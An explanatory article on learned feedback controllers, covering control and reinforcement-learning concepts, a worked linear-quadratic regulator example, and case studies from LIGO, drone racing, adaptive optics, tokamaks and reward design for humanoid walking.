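# Learned Feedback Controllers: Training Them to Reach an Objective Efficiently, and Why They Are Hard to Get Right

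## What a learned feedback controller is

A feedback controller is a device or program that measures a system, acts on it in response, and measures again. A car's cruise control, for example, reads the speed, compares it with the speed the driver set, adjusts the throttle slightly, and reads the speed again a fraction of a second later. When the car slows on a hill, the next reading shows the drop and the controller opens the throttle further, so it doesn't need a map of the hills. A fixed throttle would work as well on a flat, windless road, but the car would slow down on every climb.

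A learned feedback controller does the same job, but its rule for acting comes from trial and error. Engineers designing an ordinary cruise control derive the rule from equations for the engine and the car's weight, or tune a few constants by hand. In the learned version, a training program tries throttle settings on a real car or, far more often, in a simulation, scores the results, and adjusts the rule to improve the score. Reinforcement learning is the usual family of methods for this. The resulting rule may be a single number, as in the example worked below, or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers.

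Most of the vocabulary predates learned controllers. In his 1960 paper *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, Rudolf Kalman called the physical object under control the plant, and gave a car, an aeroplane and a chemical reactor as examples. Inputs are the quantities a controller can change, such as the position of the accelerator. Outputs are the quantities it can measure directly, such as the speed on the speedometer. The closed loop is the plant and the controller running together, each responding to the other.

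### State, reward and return

The state of a plant, in Kalman's definition, is the smallest set of numbers needed at a given moment to predict the plant's behaviour from then on. For a pendulum, these are the angle and the speed of swing. The angle alone is not enough, because a pendulum that hangs straight down may be at rest or moving at its fastest. Measurements often leave out part of the state. A single photograph of the pendulum, for example, shows the angle but not the speed, so a controller that works from photographs has to compare several to recover the speed.

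The action is what the controller does at one step, and the policy is the rule that turns measurements into actions. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that describes the field in the language of control engineering, Recht (2018) lets a policy depend on the whole history of states and actions. If the controller can measure the full state, the best action depends only on the current state. Control engineers write x for the state and u for the action, while most reinforcement learning textbooks, including Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), use s and a.

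At each step the training program also computes a reward, a number that is high when things go well. A cost is a negative reward. For the cruise control, the cost might be the squared error in speed plus a small penalty for fuel use. The designer defines the reward, which is distinct from the task metric, the measure of success that people care about. Here the task metric might be how often drivers get annoyed and switch the cruise control off.

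One step's reward matters less than the total. The return is the sum of rewards over a run of the controlled plant, usually with later rewards scaled down. Training looks for the policy π that makes the expected return as large as possible:

J(π) = E[ r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + γ³·r(3) + … ]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and E is the average over everything random: gusts, sensor noise, the starting state, and any randomness in the policy itself. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts 37 per cent as much as the same reward now. Recht accepts the discount mostly for mathematical convenience and warns that it becomes one more setting to tune. It can also change which policy is best, sometimes at the expense of stability.

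The value function V(x) is the expected return when the plant starts in state x and the policy acts from there on. The value of a state equals the reward at this step plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This relation makes V useful because it lets a program improve its estimate of V after every step, without waiting for the end of a long run. A network that holds such an estimate is called a critic. Many methods instead estimate the Q-function, which is the expected return for a given state and first action, with the policy choosing all later actions.

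### Efficiency and stability

A controller can be called efficient because it reaches its target with little time, energy or wear, or because it learned from little experience. These two properties are almost unrelated. One walking robot may have an economical gait after billions of steps of simulated practice, while another learns a staggering gait within an hour.

Economy of movement is the older concern, and it requires choosing what to economise on. Kalman proved that a suitable linear rule can bring a controllable plant with n state variables to its target in at most n steps, and pointed out that a designer who allows more steps can save energy. Economy of learning, or sample efficiency, is measured by the number of samples used. Recht counts m trials of L steps each as m × L samples. Even with this measure, it is open whether the better method is the one that reaches a fixed reward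 with the fewest samples or the one that gets the highest reward from a fixed number of samples, and the two criteria can rank methods differently.

Closed-loop stability is a property of the plant and controller together, rather than of the controller alone. *A Paradigm Transition Bridging Control Theory and Machine Learning* (Quan, 2026) illustrates stability with the standard example of a ball at the bottom of a bowl, which rolls back after a push, and a ball on top of a hill, which does not. A loop is Lyapunov stable if a small disturbance stays small, and asymptotically stable if the disturbance also dies away. Stronger notions of stability cover plants that are constantly disturbed.

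Training stability is a property of the learning process. A run is one complete training from scratch with its own random seed, and it is stable if performance improves steadily and does not diverge or collapse. A run can jump abruptly between policies even though each one keeps the plant under control, and it can also converge smoothly to a policy that destroys the plant, as in a case described below.

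Achieving the best possible return does not guarantee a stable loop either. Quan treats stability and optimality as separate goals, and a trivial case shows why. If the objective penalizes only control effort, the optimal policy is to do nothing, even if that leaves the plant unstable.

### A plant with one variable

The smallest example that has all of these parts is a plant whose state is one number, x, the distance from a target at zero:

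x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t)

Without control, the plant's distance from the target grows by a factor of 1.2 at every step. From x = 1, it reaches 6.2 after ten steps. The cost at each step is x² + u², which weights distance and effort equally, and there is no discount (γ = 1). This is a linear quadratic regulator problem, meaning that the plant is linear and the cost is quadratic. Recht recommends testing methods on the regulator, arguing that a complicated method that fails on a simple problem has a flaw.

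Suppose that the lowest possible total cost from state x is P·x² for some number P. The relation between neighbouring steps then reads

P·x² = the minimum over u of [ x² + u² + P·(1.2x + u)² ]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −1.2P/(1 + P)·x. Putting that action back into the bracket leaves an equation for P alone:

P = 1 + 1.44·P/(1 + P), or P² − 1.44P − 1 = 0

The positive root is P = 1.952. The best rule is therefore u = −0.794x, which multiplies the state by 1.2 − 0.794 = 0.406 at each step. From x = 1, the state goes to 0.406, then 0.165, then 0.067.

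The equation for P is the one-variable form of the Riccati equation. For a plant x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) with many variables and the cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu, the Riccati equation is P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA, and the rule is u = −Kx with K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA. Standard software solves it almost instantly. *Kalman on dynamics and control* (Bernhard and Deschamps, 2017) also describes a method that works backwards in time. It starts with P = 0 after the last step and applies the equation once for each step before it. For the example plant, this gives 1, 1.72, 1.911, 1.945, 1.951 and then 1.952, so a controller with six steps left already has nearly the same rule as one that runs forever.

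What do other rules cost? Under u = −Kx the state after t steps is (1.2 − K)ᵗ times its starting value. From x = 1, the cost at step t is therefore (1 + K²)·(1.2 − K)²ᵗ. These costs form a geometric series, and their sum is

J(K) = (1 + K²) / (1 − (1.2 − K)²)

The series has a finite sum only if 1.2 − K lies between −1 and 1, so K must be between 0.2 and 2.2. Within that range the loop is asymptotically stable. At either end of the range the distance from the target never shrinks, and outside the range it grows.

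| K | State multiplied each step by | Cost of distance | Cost of effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 0.367 | 0.833 | 3.273 | 0.440 | 3.713 |
| 0.794 | 0.406 | 1.198 | 0.754 | 1.952 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.440 | 2.440 |
| 2.0 | −0.8 | 2.778 | 11.111 | 13.889 |
| 2.3 | −1.1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The gain K = 1.2 is the fastest. It brings the state to zero in a single step, but its cost is 25 per cent above the optimum. The gain K = 0.367 uses the least effort of any rule that still brings the state to zero, but it works slowly. Each of these gains is optimal for a different cost, depending on the weights on x² and u². The gain K = 2 overcorrects, so the state jumps from one side of the target to the other as it shrinks.

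Recht notes that with a quadratic cost, random disturbances raise the cost but don't change the best rule. If independent pushes with mean zero and variance σ² act on the example plant at every step, the best rule is still u = −0.794x, and the pushes add an average of 1.952σ² to the cost per step. The total cost over an endless run is then infinite, which is one reason to use an average or a discounted sum.

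### When the plant is unknown

Everything so far relied on knowing the number 1.2. Suppose instead that the plant is x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) and a is unknown. *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (Sutton, Barto and Williams, 1991) distinguishes indirect methods, which estimate a model of the plant and compute the rule from it, from direct methods, which adjust the rule without forming a model.

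Without noise, the indirect route needs only one step to find a, since a = (x(t+1) − u(t))/x(t). With noise, one records many steps and picks the value of a that fits them best, and the estimate will be somewhat off. Recht warns that the estimate for a slightly unstable plant can come out below 1. The plant then appears to settle by itself, and the computed rule does not account for the instability. How much this matters depends on the cost. If a is estimated at 0.95 when it is really 1.2, the Riccati equation with the cost x² + u² gives K = 0.577. The true plant is still stable under this rule, and the total cost is 12 per cent above the minimum. With the cost x² + 100u², which weights effort a hundred times as heavily, the same estimate gives K = 0.058, and the true state grows by 14 per cent a step. The correct a would give K = 0.384, which is stable. Recht favours estimating the likely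 size of the error along with the model, and choosing a rule that works for every plant within that margin.

The direct way to find K is to try different values and keep those that give a low cost. Starting from x = 1, the cost is 2.451 with K = 0.5 and 2.083 with K = 1, so the search moves towards larger K. For this plant, the cost has only one local minimum between K = 0.2 and K = 2.2, and a search that lowers the cost in small enough steps will reach it at K = 0.794. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) extends the result to plants with many variables, where it is much less obvious.

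But trials are finite, and a short one can rank the rules wrongly. Over three steps from x = 1, the unstable gain K = 0.1 has a cost of 3.71, while the stable gain K = 2 has a cost of 10.25. Over ten steps the order reverses, with a cost of 27.5 for the unstable gain and 13.7 for the stable one. Training on three-step trials would therefore favor the unstable gain.

Trials also need some variety. Suppose the strength of the action is unknown too, and the plant is x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t). If every action is exactly −Kx, the recorded states obey x(t+1) = (a − bK)·x(t), and no amount of such data can determine a and b separately. The controller therefore has to explore, which means adding something to its actions, usually random noise, and performing a little worse for a while to learn what those actions do.

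Bradtke's *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Linear Quadratic Regulation*, an early study of this problem, illustrates both requirements and the trap mentioned earlier. Bradtke learned the Q-function of a linear plant from trials, without a model. The method's convergence theorem requires persistent exploration and a first controller that already stabilises the plant. Bradtke tested the method on a simulated flexible beam with 20 state variables, pushed at one point. The Q-function had 231 unknown coefficients, which Bradtke estimated from 500 steps of data before improving the control rule and repeating the process. After eight rounds, or about 4,000 steps, the rule was so close to optimal that the computer's precision limited further improvement.

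That method evaluates one policy at a time. Bradtke also tried learning the optimal Q-function directly, which looked like a shortcut, but gave a one-variable example in which this can fail. For the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) with cost x² + u² and γ = 0.9, the learning equations have two solutions. One gives the optimal rule, u = −0.588x. The other gives u = +1.70x, which pushes the state away from the target and multiplies it by 2.7 at every step. In the experiments, training was stable in both cases and converged to whichever solution was close enough to the starting guess.

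The spurious solution arises because a Riccati equation in one variable is quadratic and so has two roots. For the plant with a = 1.2, the second root is P = −0.512, and the corresponding control rule multiplies the state by 2.46 at every step. A negative P would mean a negative total cost, which is impossible when every step has a positive cost, so anyone solving the equation by hand would discard this root. Bradtke's algorithm did not include this check. It is easy to add in one dimension, but it is much harder to say what the equivalent check would be for a neural network with a million parameters.

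### Where the ideas came from

*The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) uses the words policy, return and state variable in nearly their present sense. It studies decisions made in stages, with examples from factory scheduling to gold mining. The classical approach compared all possible sequences of decisions. Bellman objected that this required far too much information, and that a rule giving the next decision from the current state is enough. The principle of optimality makes such a rule computable. Whatever the first decision was, the remaining ones must be optimal for the state it led to. Control engineers of the time mostly studied how a plant with one input and one output responded to sine waves. Bernhard and Deschamps describe how three papers by Kalman in 1960 made the state central to control theory. One of them, the *General Theory*, used Bellman's principle to prove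 that the optimal regulator exists exactly when the plant is controllable, and that its rule is unique and linear. Another introduced the Kalman filter, which estimates a state that the sensors do not fully measure. Later work established that, for linear plants with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, a controller can use that estimate in the regulator's rule as if it were the true state and still be optimal.

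Kalman's formulas need a model of the plant. Adaptive control developed over the same decades to work without an exact one. Its goal, according to Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, is "real-time control of uncertain dynamic systems through adaptation and learning". Sutton and colleagues observed in 1991 that most of that work dealt with following a given reference trajectory, and little of it with optimising a cost when nobody knows the right trajectory in advance, as with a robot that has to walk. Reinforcement learning approached the optimising problem using an idea from the psychology of animal learning, that an action followed by a satisfactory result becomes more likely. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, balanced a pole on a moving cart with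 two simple adaptive units. One chose the pushes, and the other learned to predict failure, since the only training signal came when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of its track. In 1991 Sutton and colleagues described reinforcement learning as dynamic programming that uses experience in place of a model, and so as a direct form of adaptive optimal control. The linear problem has remained in use as a test since then, for example in *Comparative Study of Q-Learning for State-Feedback LQG Control with an Unknown Model* (2025), more than thirty years after Bradtke's beam.

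## Deciding whether to learn the controller

Nobody needs to train a network for the plant with a = 1.2, since the Riccati equation already gives the best gain. Learning is worth considering where conventional methods fall short. It is hard to tell how often they do, partly because many published comparisons test a carefully trained network against a carelessly tuned conventional controller.

### The conventional options

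A PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) adds three terms, which are proportional to the present error, the running sum of past errors, and the error's rate of change. It needs no equations for the plant, since an engineer can tune the three gains by watching how the plant responds. The running sum corrects for a constant push on the plant. If a push d acts on the example plant at every step, the rule u = −0.794x leaves the state stuck at 1.68d. Subtracting a further 0.1 times the running sum removes this offset, because the sum keeps growing until it cancels the push. PID suits plants with one measurement and one actuator. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) describes fusion devices, where several loops share the same actuators and retuning one loop changes how the others behave.

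The linear-quadratic regulator needs the matrices A and B, and either the full state or a Kalman filter's estimate of it. With the cost x² + u², it tolerated a sizeable error in a, as shown earlier. Hard limits, which the regulator's formula does not take into account, are a bigger problem. If the actuator of the example plant cannot push harder than 0.5, no controller can bring the state back from beyond x = 2.5, where the state grows faster than the actuator can reduce it.

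At every step, model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to plan a sequence of actions over a limited horizon, subject to limits on actions and states. It applies only the first action, then measures the plant and plans again. The model must predict well over the whole horizon, and the computer must finish each plan in time. The horizon must also be long enough to keep the plant stable. With the cost x² + 100u², a plan for the example plant that includes the next seven states in the cost gives a gain of 0.196, just below the 0.2 needed for stability, so the state slowly grows. Including eight states gives a gain of 0.236, which is stable.

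### Deep Loop Shaping at LIGO

The most detailed case for learning comes from LIGO, an American observatory that detects gravitational waves through tiny changes in the distance between mirrors four kilometres apart. Feedback loops keep the mirrors pointing the right way. The loops have to act strongly below 3 Hz, where ground vibration disturbs the mirrors most. Between 10 and 30 Hz, the angle sensors pick up almost only their own noise. A controller that responds to this noise shakes the mirrors and hides gravitational waves. A filter that cuts off sharply between the two bands would help, but it delays the signal, which brings the loop closer to instability.

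*Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (Buchli, Tracey and colleagues, 2025) addresses the hardest of these loops, common-hard-pitch. Without control, the pressure of the laser light makes this part of the plant unstable. Engineers had refined its linear controller by hand for over a decade, but it still did not fully meet the specification.

The team first identified a linear model with one input, one output, and two noise sources, ground motion and the sensor. To do this, they left the existing controller running, added random noise to the actuator command, and measured the response at each frequency. The added noise had to be weak because a strong disturbance can take the interferometer out of its working state, and recovery takes 30 to 90 minutes.

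They then wrote the objective in terms of frequencies. One filter extracts the slow part of the pointing error, and others extract the parts of the controller's action between 8 and 30 Hz and above 30 Hz. The program converts each filter's output to a score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the scores, so the product is low unless the policy meets every requirement.

They trained the policy with maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), in which a critic estimates the return of sampled actions and the policy shifts towards the better ones, with a limit on how far it can move in one update. About fifty copies of the simulator supplied experience in episodes of 1,024 simulated seconds, or 262,144 actions each. As a form of domain randomisation, the program varied the strength of the ground noise between episodes and moved the frequency of the unstable mode by up to 20 per cent. The policy's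 input covered the last 256 time steps, or one second.

Before deployment, the team removed the policy's exploratory randomness and froze its weights, so it no longer learned. They tested it in simulation against delays, shocks and plant changes, some beyond anything in training, and then ran it on the observatory.

On 5 December 2024 the policy controlled the loop alone for 12.5 minutes. Its action between 10 and 30 Hz had a root-mean-square size of 0.025 in the control system's units, compared with 0.79 for the linear controller in the minutes just before. The noise therefore fell 32-fold, and in some narrower bands the reduction reached a factor of 100. An earlier policy ran for 55 minutes in August and reduced the noise only about fourfold. The two runs lasted 67.5 minutes in total, and the headline figure comes only from the December run.

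The pointing error tripled, from 11.3 to 33 units. By the published calibration, 33 units is about 80 nanoradians, still well within the limit of 250. The linear controller had been holding the mirrors much steadier at low frequencies than the specification required, which added noise in the band that astronomers care about. Part of the improvement therefore came from letting the mirrors move more at low frequencies, which the specification already allowed.

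A conventional method could in principle make the same trade, and Buchli and colleagues tried this in simulation. They used convex optimisation, which reliably finds the best linear filter when the specifications form a problem with no false minima. The resulting controllers were predicted to perform about as well as the network, but the team judged them unfit for the observatory because they were themselves unstable and overreacted to shocks. If one lost its connection to the plant, its output would grow without limit. When a simulated burst arrived close to the frequency of the unstable mode, the optimised linear controller responded violently, while the network responded mildly. The team attributes the mild response to a function at the network's output that limits the size of its actions.

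This makes the case for learning weaker than a 32-fold reduction suggests, but does not eliminate it. With the same length of history, the network beat the optimised linear controllers in simulation, and it stabilised the plant alone while they relied on an auxiliary controller. However, the constraint that kept the linear designs robust was stricter than necessary, so better linear designs may exist, and none of those tried ran on the hardware. The network's deciding advantage was its bounded response to large disturbances, which is also what engineers use MPC for.

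The network's output was also less steady than the linear controller's, with weak bursts above 5 Hz that could matter once the detector becomes more sensitive. Extrapolating from one loop, Tracey and Buchli (2025) suggest in *Using AI to perceive the universe in greater depth* that controlling all of LIGO's mirror loops this way could help astronomers detect hundreds more events a year.

### Drone racing, and what makes a fair comparison

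At LIGO, a good part of the improvement came from the choice of objective. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) ran experiments to separate the effect of the objective from that of the optimiser. The task was to fly a drone through a series of gates as fast as possible. One conventional controller computed the fastest trajectory in advance, which took hours, and then used MPC to track it. Another, contouring control, also followed a planned path but chose its own timing along it. The learned policy had no path to follow. At each step it was rewarded for the distance gained towards the next gate, minus a small penalty for rotating quickly. It also received a bonus for finishing and a penalty for crashing.

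All three methods used the same simple model of the drone. The team tested them on that model with some parameters varied, on a more realistic simulator, and on a real drone. The table gives average lap times and the share of successful flights.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | no finish, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
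| Real drone | no finish, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The learned policy had the slowest laps of the three methods when the model was nearly right, but it kept finishing when the model was wrong. The conventional methods can also finish if they slow down. In earlier work, trajectory tracking completed every real flight in 6.12 seconds with its thrust held below the maximum, and contouring control took about 5.8 seconds after an expert had tuned it at the track. In practice, learning therefore saves around half a second a lap on this track.

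To find the cause, Song and colleagues trained a policy on the same trajectory-tracking cost that MPC used. It tracked less accurately than MPC, and both failed on the realistic simulator. They then changed only the learning objective, this time without domain randomisation. The policy that maximised progress towards the gates coped with the realistic simulator, while the one that tracked a trajectory failed. A fast trajectory leaves no spare thrust, so a drone that falls behind cannot catch up, and a controller that is built to keep to the planned timing will cut the corners of the path trying to. Song and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning was no better as an optimiser and won because it could optimise a better objective.

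The policy also beat three champion human pilots, with the help of a motion-capture system that measured the drone's position almost perfectly. *Race to Recovery*, a later paper on safety systems for cars, reviews racing and drifting results up to 2026 and ranks reinforcement learning ahead of MPC as the strongest demonstrated approach at the limit of handling.

Racing is an extreme task, but Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, examined the more ordinary problem of making a quadrotor follow a moving target. They compared learned policies with a conventional geometric controller, which computes the acceleration needed to correct the position and then the tilt that produces it. They found that earlier studies had often favoured the learned policy by optimising only its parameters for the test objective, training only it on the test trajectories, and giving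 only it the upcoming points of the trajectory.

Kunapuli and colleagues compared a neural network with a geometric controller, giving both the same advantages. They used an automatic search to tune the geometric controller's eight gains on the same reward that trained the network's 275,717 parameters. In 1,000 simulated trials on the quadrotor, the network scored 14.2 out of 15 and the geometric controller scored 13.4. With an arm fixed to the quadrotor, the network scored 13.6 and the geometric controller scored 13.8. The network corrected large errors faster but settled slightly off target, while the geometric controller's error went to zero.

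How much this matters depends on the task. When the drone had 1.09 seconds' notice to catch a ball, the network caught every ball and the geometric controller caught 37 per cent. With 1.99 seconds' notice, the network caught 99 per cent and the geometric controller 97 per cent.

They also tested how much each method relied on a realistic simulator. A network trained without motor delays and limits scored 2.9 out of 15 when tested with them, while the geometric controller, tuned in the same simple simulator, scored 12.7. This shows that a learned controller can need a better model than a conventional one does. The failure is avoidable, though, since Song's policy also came from a simple model and flew well on real hardware.

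### Learning on the telescope

The LIGO and drone policies were trained in simulators and then stayed fixed, whereas PO4AO (Policy Optimization for Adaptive Optics) learns on the real plant and keeps learning while it runs. Adaptive optics removes atmospheric blur from a telescope's images. A sensor measures the distortion of the incoming light, and a deformable mirror cancels it hundreds of times a second. The usual controller is an integrator, the I in PID, which adds a fixed fraction of each measured error to the previous command. By the time the mirror moves, the wind has shifted the air, so the correction is always late.

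*On-sky demonstration of reinforcement learning for adaptive optics control* (Nousiainen, Chambouleyron and colleagues, 2026) tested PO4AO on a 1.52-metre telescope in France with a 241-actuator mirror running at 500 Hz. The program first runs the integrator for about 40 seconds, adding noise that shrinks over that time, to collect examples of both good and bad control. It uses these examples to train one network to predict the next sensor reading and another, the policy, to make the predicted distortion small over the next four steps. It retrains both networks every two seconds on new data.

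The team measured image quality by the Strehl ratio, the peak brightness of a star's image as a percentage of what perfect optics would give. On the second night, PO4AO reached 26.5 per cent on the bright star Vega, compared with 18.2 per cent for the integrator. On the faintest target, PO4AO and the integrator reached 18.9 and 9.9 per cent respectively. These figures are from each method's best exposure, and the integrator used a single gain that probably did not suit every star.

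On a third night, months later, the team compared PO4AO with a stronger baseline, a faster version of the integrator with its gain tuned by hand beforehand. PO4AO still did better, at 13.3 per cent to the integrator's 8.0. But the sensor data from that night showed little difference between the two, and the team could not explain why the images differed so much. They say that confirming the result would take more nights. PO4AO achieved these results even though its Python code added 0.72 milliseconds of delay and skipped about 5 per cent of frames.

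*Towards on-sky adaptive optics control using reinforcement learning* (2022) reports a similar result from an earlier laboratory test. PO4AO outperformed an integrator tuned by hand for each wind profile, in every case within 10,000 frames. But the integrator is a fairly weak baseline. Predictive controllers built on Kalman filters also address the delay, and the French test did not include one. When Nousiainen and colleagues fitted a linear rule to PO4AO's behaviour, they found that it used several past measurements and neighbouring actuators, in a direction that probably follows the wind. A linear predictive controller can use the same information, so it may achieve much of the same gain.

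### Tokamaks and cooling plants

In fusion research, the main attraction of learning the controller has been that it saves design work. A tokamak confines a hot plasma in a ring with magnetic fields, and its controller must hold the plasma's position, shape and current. Engineers usually build separate loops for these quantities, plus a program that reconstructs the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements in real time. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced this structure with one network on the Swiss tokamak TCV. The network takes 92 raw measurements and sends commands to 19 coil circuits 10,000 times a second. The designer specifies the desired plasma in the reward instead of building a loop for each quantity. The results included a configuration with two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

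*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) lists three drawbacks of learned controllers compared with conventional ones: imprecise plasma shapes, persistent offsets and long training times. The integral term in a PID controller removes such offsets, and the team did something similar by giving the policy the error and its running sum as extra inputs. This reduced the long-term offset in plasma current. Changes to the reward improved shape accuracy by up to 65 per cent in simulation, and reusing earlier policies helped cut training time for new tasks by a factor of three or more. Experiments on the TCV tokamak supported the simulated gains.

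*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites later work on other tokamaks, including a 2026 demonstration on the American machine DIII-D, which also did without shape reconstruction, and work for EAST and HL-3 in China. Conventional control has advanced too. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on the first experimental control of a tokamak plasma's shape by MPC.

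For machines that do not yet operate, simulation is the only option. Choi and colleagues trained a policy to control a plasma the size of the one planned for ITER, the international reactor under construction in France. They then tested it without retraining under different models of how heat escapes, and report that it kept control. They trained the policy only once, so we don't know how much the result would vary between training runs.

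*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live experiments at two facilities, with energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent compared with the facilities' existing control. The old rules therefore left room for improvement, but a well-built MPC might have found the same savings. The savings are also difficult to measure, because energy use depends on the weather and on how many people are in the building.

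### A linear policy as a test

Even where trial and error is the right approach, the policy may not need to be a deep network. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple Random Search Provides a Competitive Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, used policies that simply multiply the measurements by a matrix M. Their method picks a random change δ to the matrix, runs one trial with M + νδ and one with M − νδ, where ν is a small number, and moves M towards whichever did better:

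M ← M + α·[ R(M + νδ) − R(M − νδ) ]·δ

Here R is the total reward of a trial and α sets the step size. For the example plant, M is a single number, and the method is the same as the search for K described earlier. The full method averages over several random directions, keeps the most useful ones, and rescales the measurements and the step size.

On standard simulated walking tasks, training a linear policy by random search matched the sample efficiency of the best deep methods of the time and needed at least 15 times less computation than the fastest of them. Deep methods have improved since 2018, so the result no longer shows which algorithm is best, but it does suggest that some popular benchmarks were easier than they looked. Random search over linear policies also takes little enough computation to try on any new problem, and a neural network is unnecessary if it cannot outperform the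 resulting policy.

### Choosing

Few of these cases lacked a model, although that is the reason people most often give for learning a controller. The LIGO, drone and tokamak policies all trained in simulators, which somebody had to build from a model of the plant. A model good enough to train in is often good enough for a regulator or MPC, which take far less work to try. The exception is a simulator that can generate samples but is too complicated or slow for an optimiser to use at every step. Of the controllers described in detail here, only PO4AO learned its own model from live data. It could do so because the telescope produces 500 measurements a second and a safe controller was already available to start from.

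The form of the objective is a better guide. If a quadratic cost expresses what people want, the regulator finds the optimum and learning can only approximate it. MPC extends this approach to hard limits, and convex optimisation extends it to many requirements on frequency response. The case for learning is stronger when the real goal fits none of these forms and the usual substitute distorts it, as a fixed trajectory did in drone racing. Before learning a controller, it helps to check whether the conventional one is optimising the right thing. At LIGO, the old design gave more pointing accuracy than the specification required, which an engineer can correct without a neural network.

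Speed is a reason to learn the controller when decisions are frequent and planning is slow. A trained policy needs one pass through a network, which takes under 0.3 milliseconds for PO4AO, while MPC has to solve an optimisation problem for every decision. A PID controller or a regulator is faster still. A chiller responds over minutes, which leaves plenty of time to plan, so speed is not a reason to use a network there. Controllers that learn as they run must also finish training in time. PO4AO's training cycle takes about 0.76 seconds for the French telescope's mirror, but 4.4 seconds for a mirror of the size planned for extremely large telescopes.

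The consequences of failure can outweigh the other considerations. For a linear controller, an engineer can calculate how much extra gain or delay would make the loop unstable. Buchli and colleagues had no such calculation for their network and relied on simulated tests. An 85 per cent success rate is acceptable for a racing drone in an empty hall, but not for one that flies over people, even with run-time safeguards. It was acceptable for PO4AO to learn on the real telescope because a bad command there spoils only a few seconds of observation.

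## Writing the objective as a reward

To train a controller, a team must turn the task metric into a reward, a number that a program can compute at every step. For a walking robot, the metric might be whether it crosses the room without falling. The most literal reward is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, which is called a sparse reward. This matches the aim, but an untrained robot never arrives, so every policy scores 0 and the scores give the training program no way to rank them.

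A second weakness is that small changes to the controller may leave the reward unchanged. In the example plant, suppose the reward is 1 if the state, starting from x = 1, is within 0.1 of the target after ten steps, and 0 otherwise. The rule u = −Kx earns this reward for every K between 0.406 and 1.994. A search that makes small changes to K therefore gets only zeros if it starts at K = 0.2 and only ones if it starts at K = 1.9, even though the rule wastes a lot of effort at K = 1.9. The cost x² + u² is dense, meaning that it scores every step, and the search can use it to find which way to change K from either starting point.

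Dense rewards usually contain the designer's guesses about what leads to success. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) recommend that a reward measure outcomes rather than prescribe how to achieve them. They reviewed 19 papers on learned driving and judged that 13 broke this rule, for example by rewarding cars for overtaking or for staying near the centre of the lane. Such terms can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the policy can reach, and a designer who tracks only learning speed will not notice the loss.

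### A walking reward

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues give the full reward they used to train a simulated humanoid to run at a commanded speed. The basic version adds together eight terms at each step.

| Term | Weight | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways velocity | 10 | exp(−error²/0.5) |
| Turning rate | 5 | exp(−error²/0.5) |
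| Change in joint commands | −0.001 | squared rate of change |
| Jerkiness of joint commands | −0.0001 | squared change in that change |
| Torque | −0.0001 | sum of squares over the joints |
| Torque near the motor's limit | −0.01 | excess over 80% of the limit |
| Joint angle near its limit | −10 | excess over 90% of the limit |
| Termination | −100 | charged once |

Only the first two terms concern the task. They are tracking terms, which reach their maximum when the robot follows the command exactly. An error of 0.5 m/s earns 6.1 of the 10 points for velocity, an error of 1 m/s earns 1.4, and an error of 2 m/s earns 0.003. A tracking term of this shape is therefore almost as uninformative as a sparse reward when the robot is far from the target. Training draws the commands at random, and the slow ones give a controller early in training errors small enough to learn from.

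The weights differ widely, but they multiply quantities in different units, so comparing them requires knowing the typical size of each quantity. If each of the ten leg joints exerts 50 newton-metres, the squared torques add up to 25,000 and the torque penalty is 2.5 points, a quarter of the velocity term's maximum.

A termination rule ends the run and subtracts 100 points when the robot tilts too far, moves or spins implausibly fast, or hits itself. The robot also loses all the reward it would have earned afterward, which can be a much larger loss. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Jeon and colleagues used, perfect tracking at 15 points a step is worth 1,500 points in total. Early in training, though, falling at once can score better than continuing. A robot that loses 2 points a step would lose 200 by continuing and only 100 by falling.

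One remedy is a small reward for every step the robot stays up, though repeated bonuses can favour longer runs and delay finishing the task (*When LLM Reward Design Fails*, 2026). Another is to start with weak penalties and strengthen them as the robot learns to stay up. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) use both remedies in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*.

Seo and colleagues also argue for short rewards. Walking rewards have often had more than twenty terms, covering posture, joint positions, foot placement and the details of each stride. Theirs has fewer than ten:

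- tracking of the commanded speed and turning rate
- tracking of a target foot height during the swing
- penalties for extreme joint positions, badly placed feet, a tilted torso and abrupt changes of action
- the reward for staying up

Nearly the same reward worked for two different humanoids and three training algorithms.

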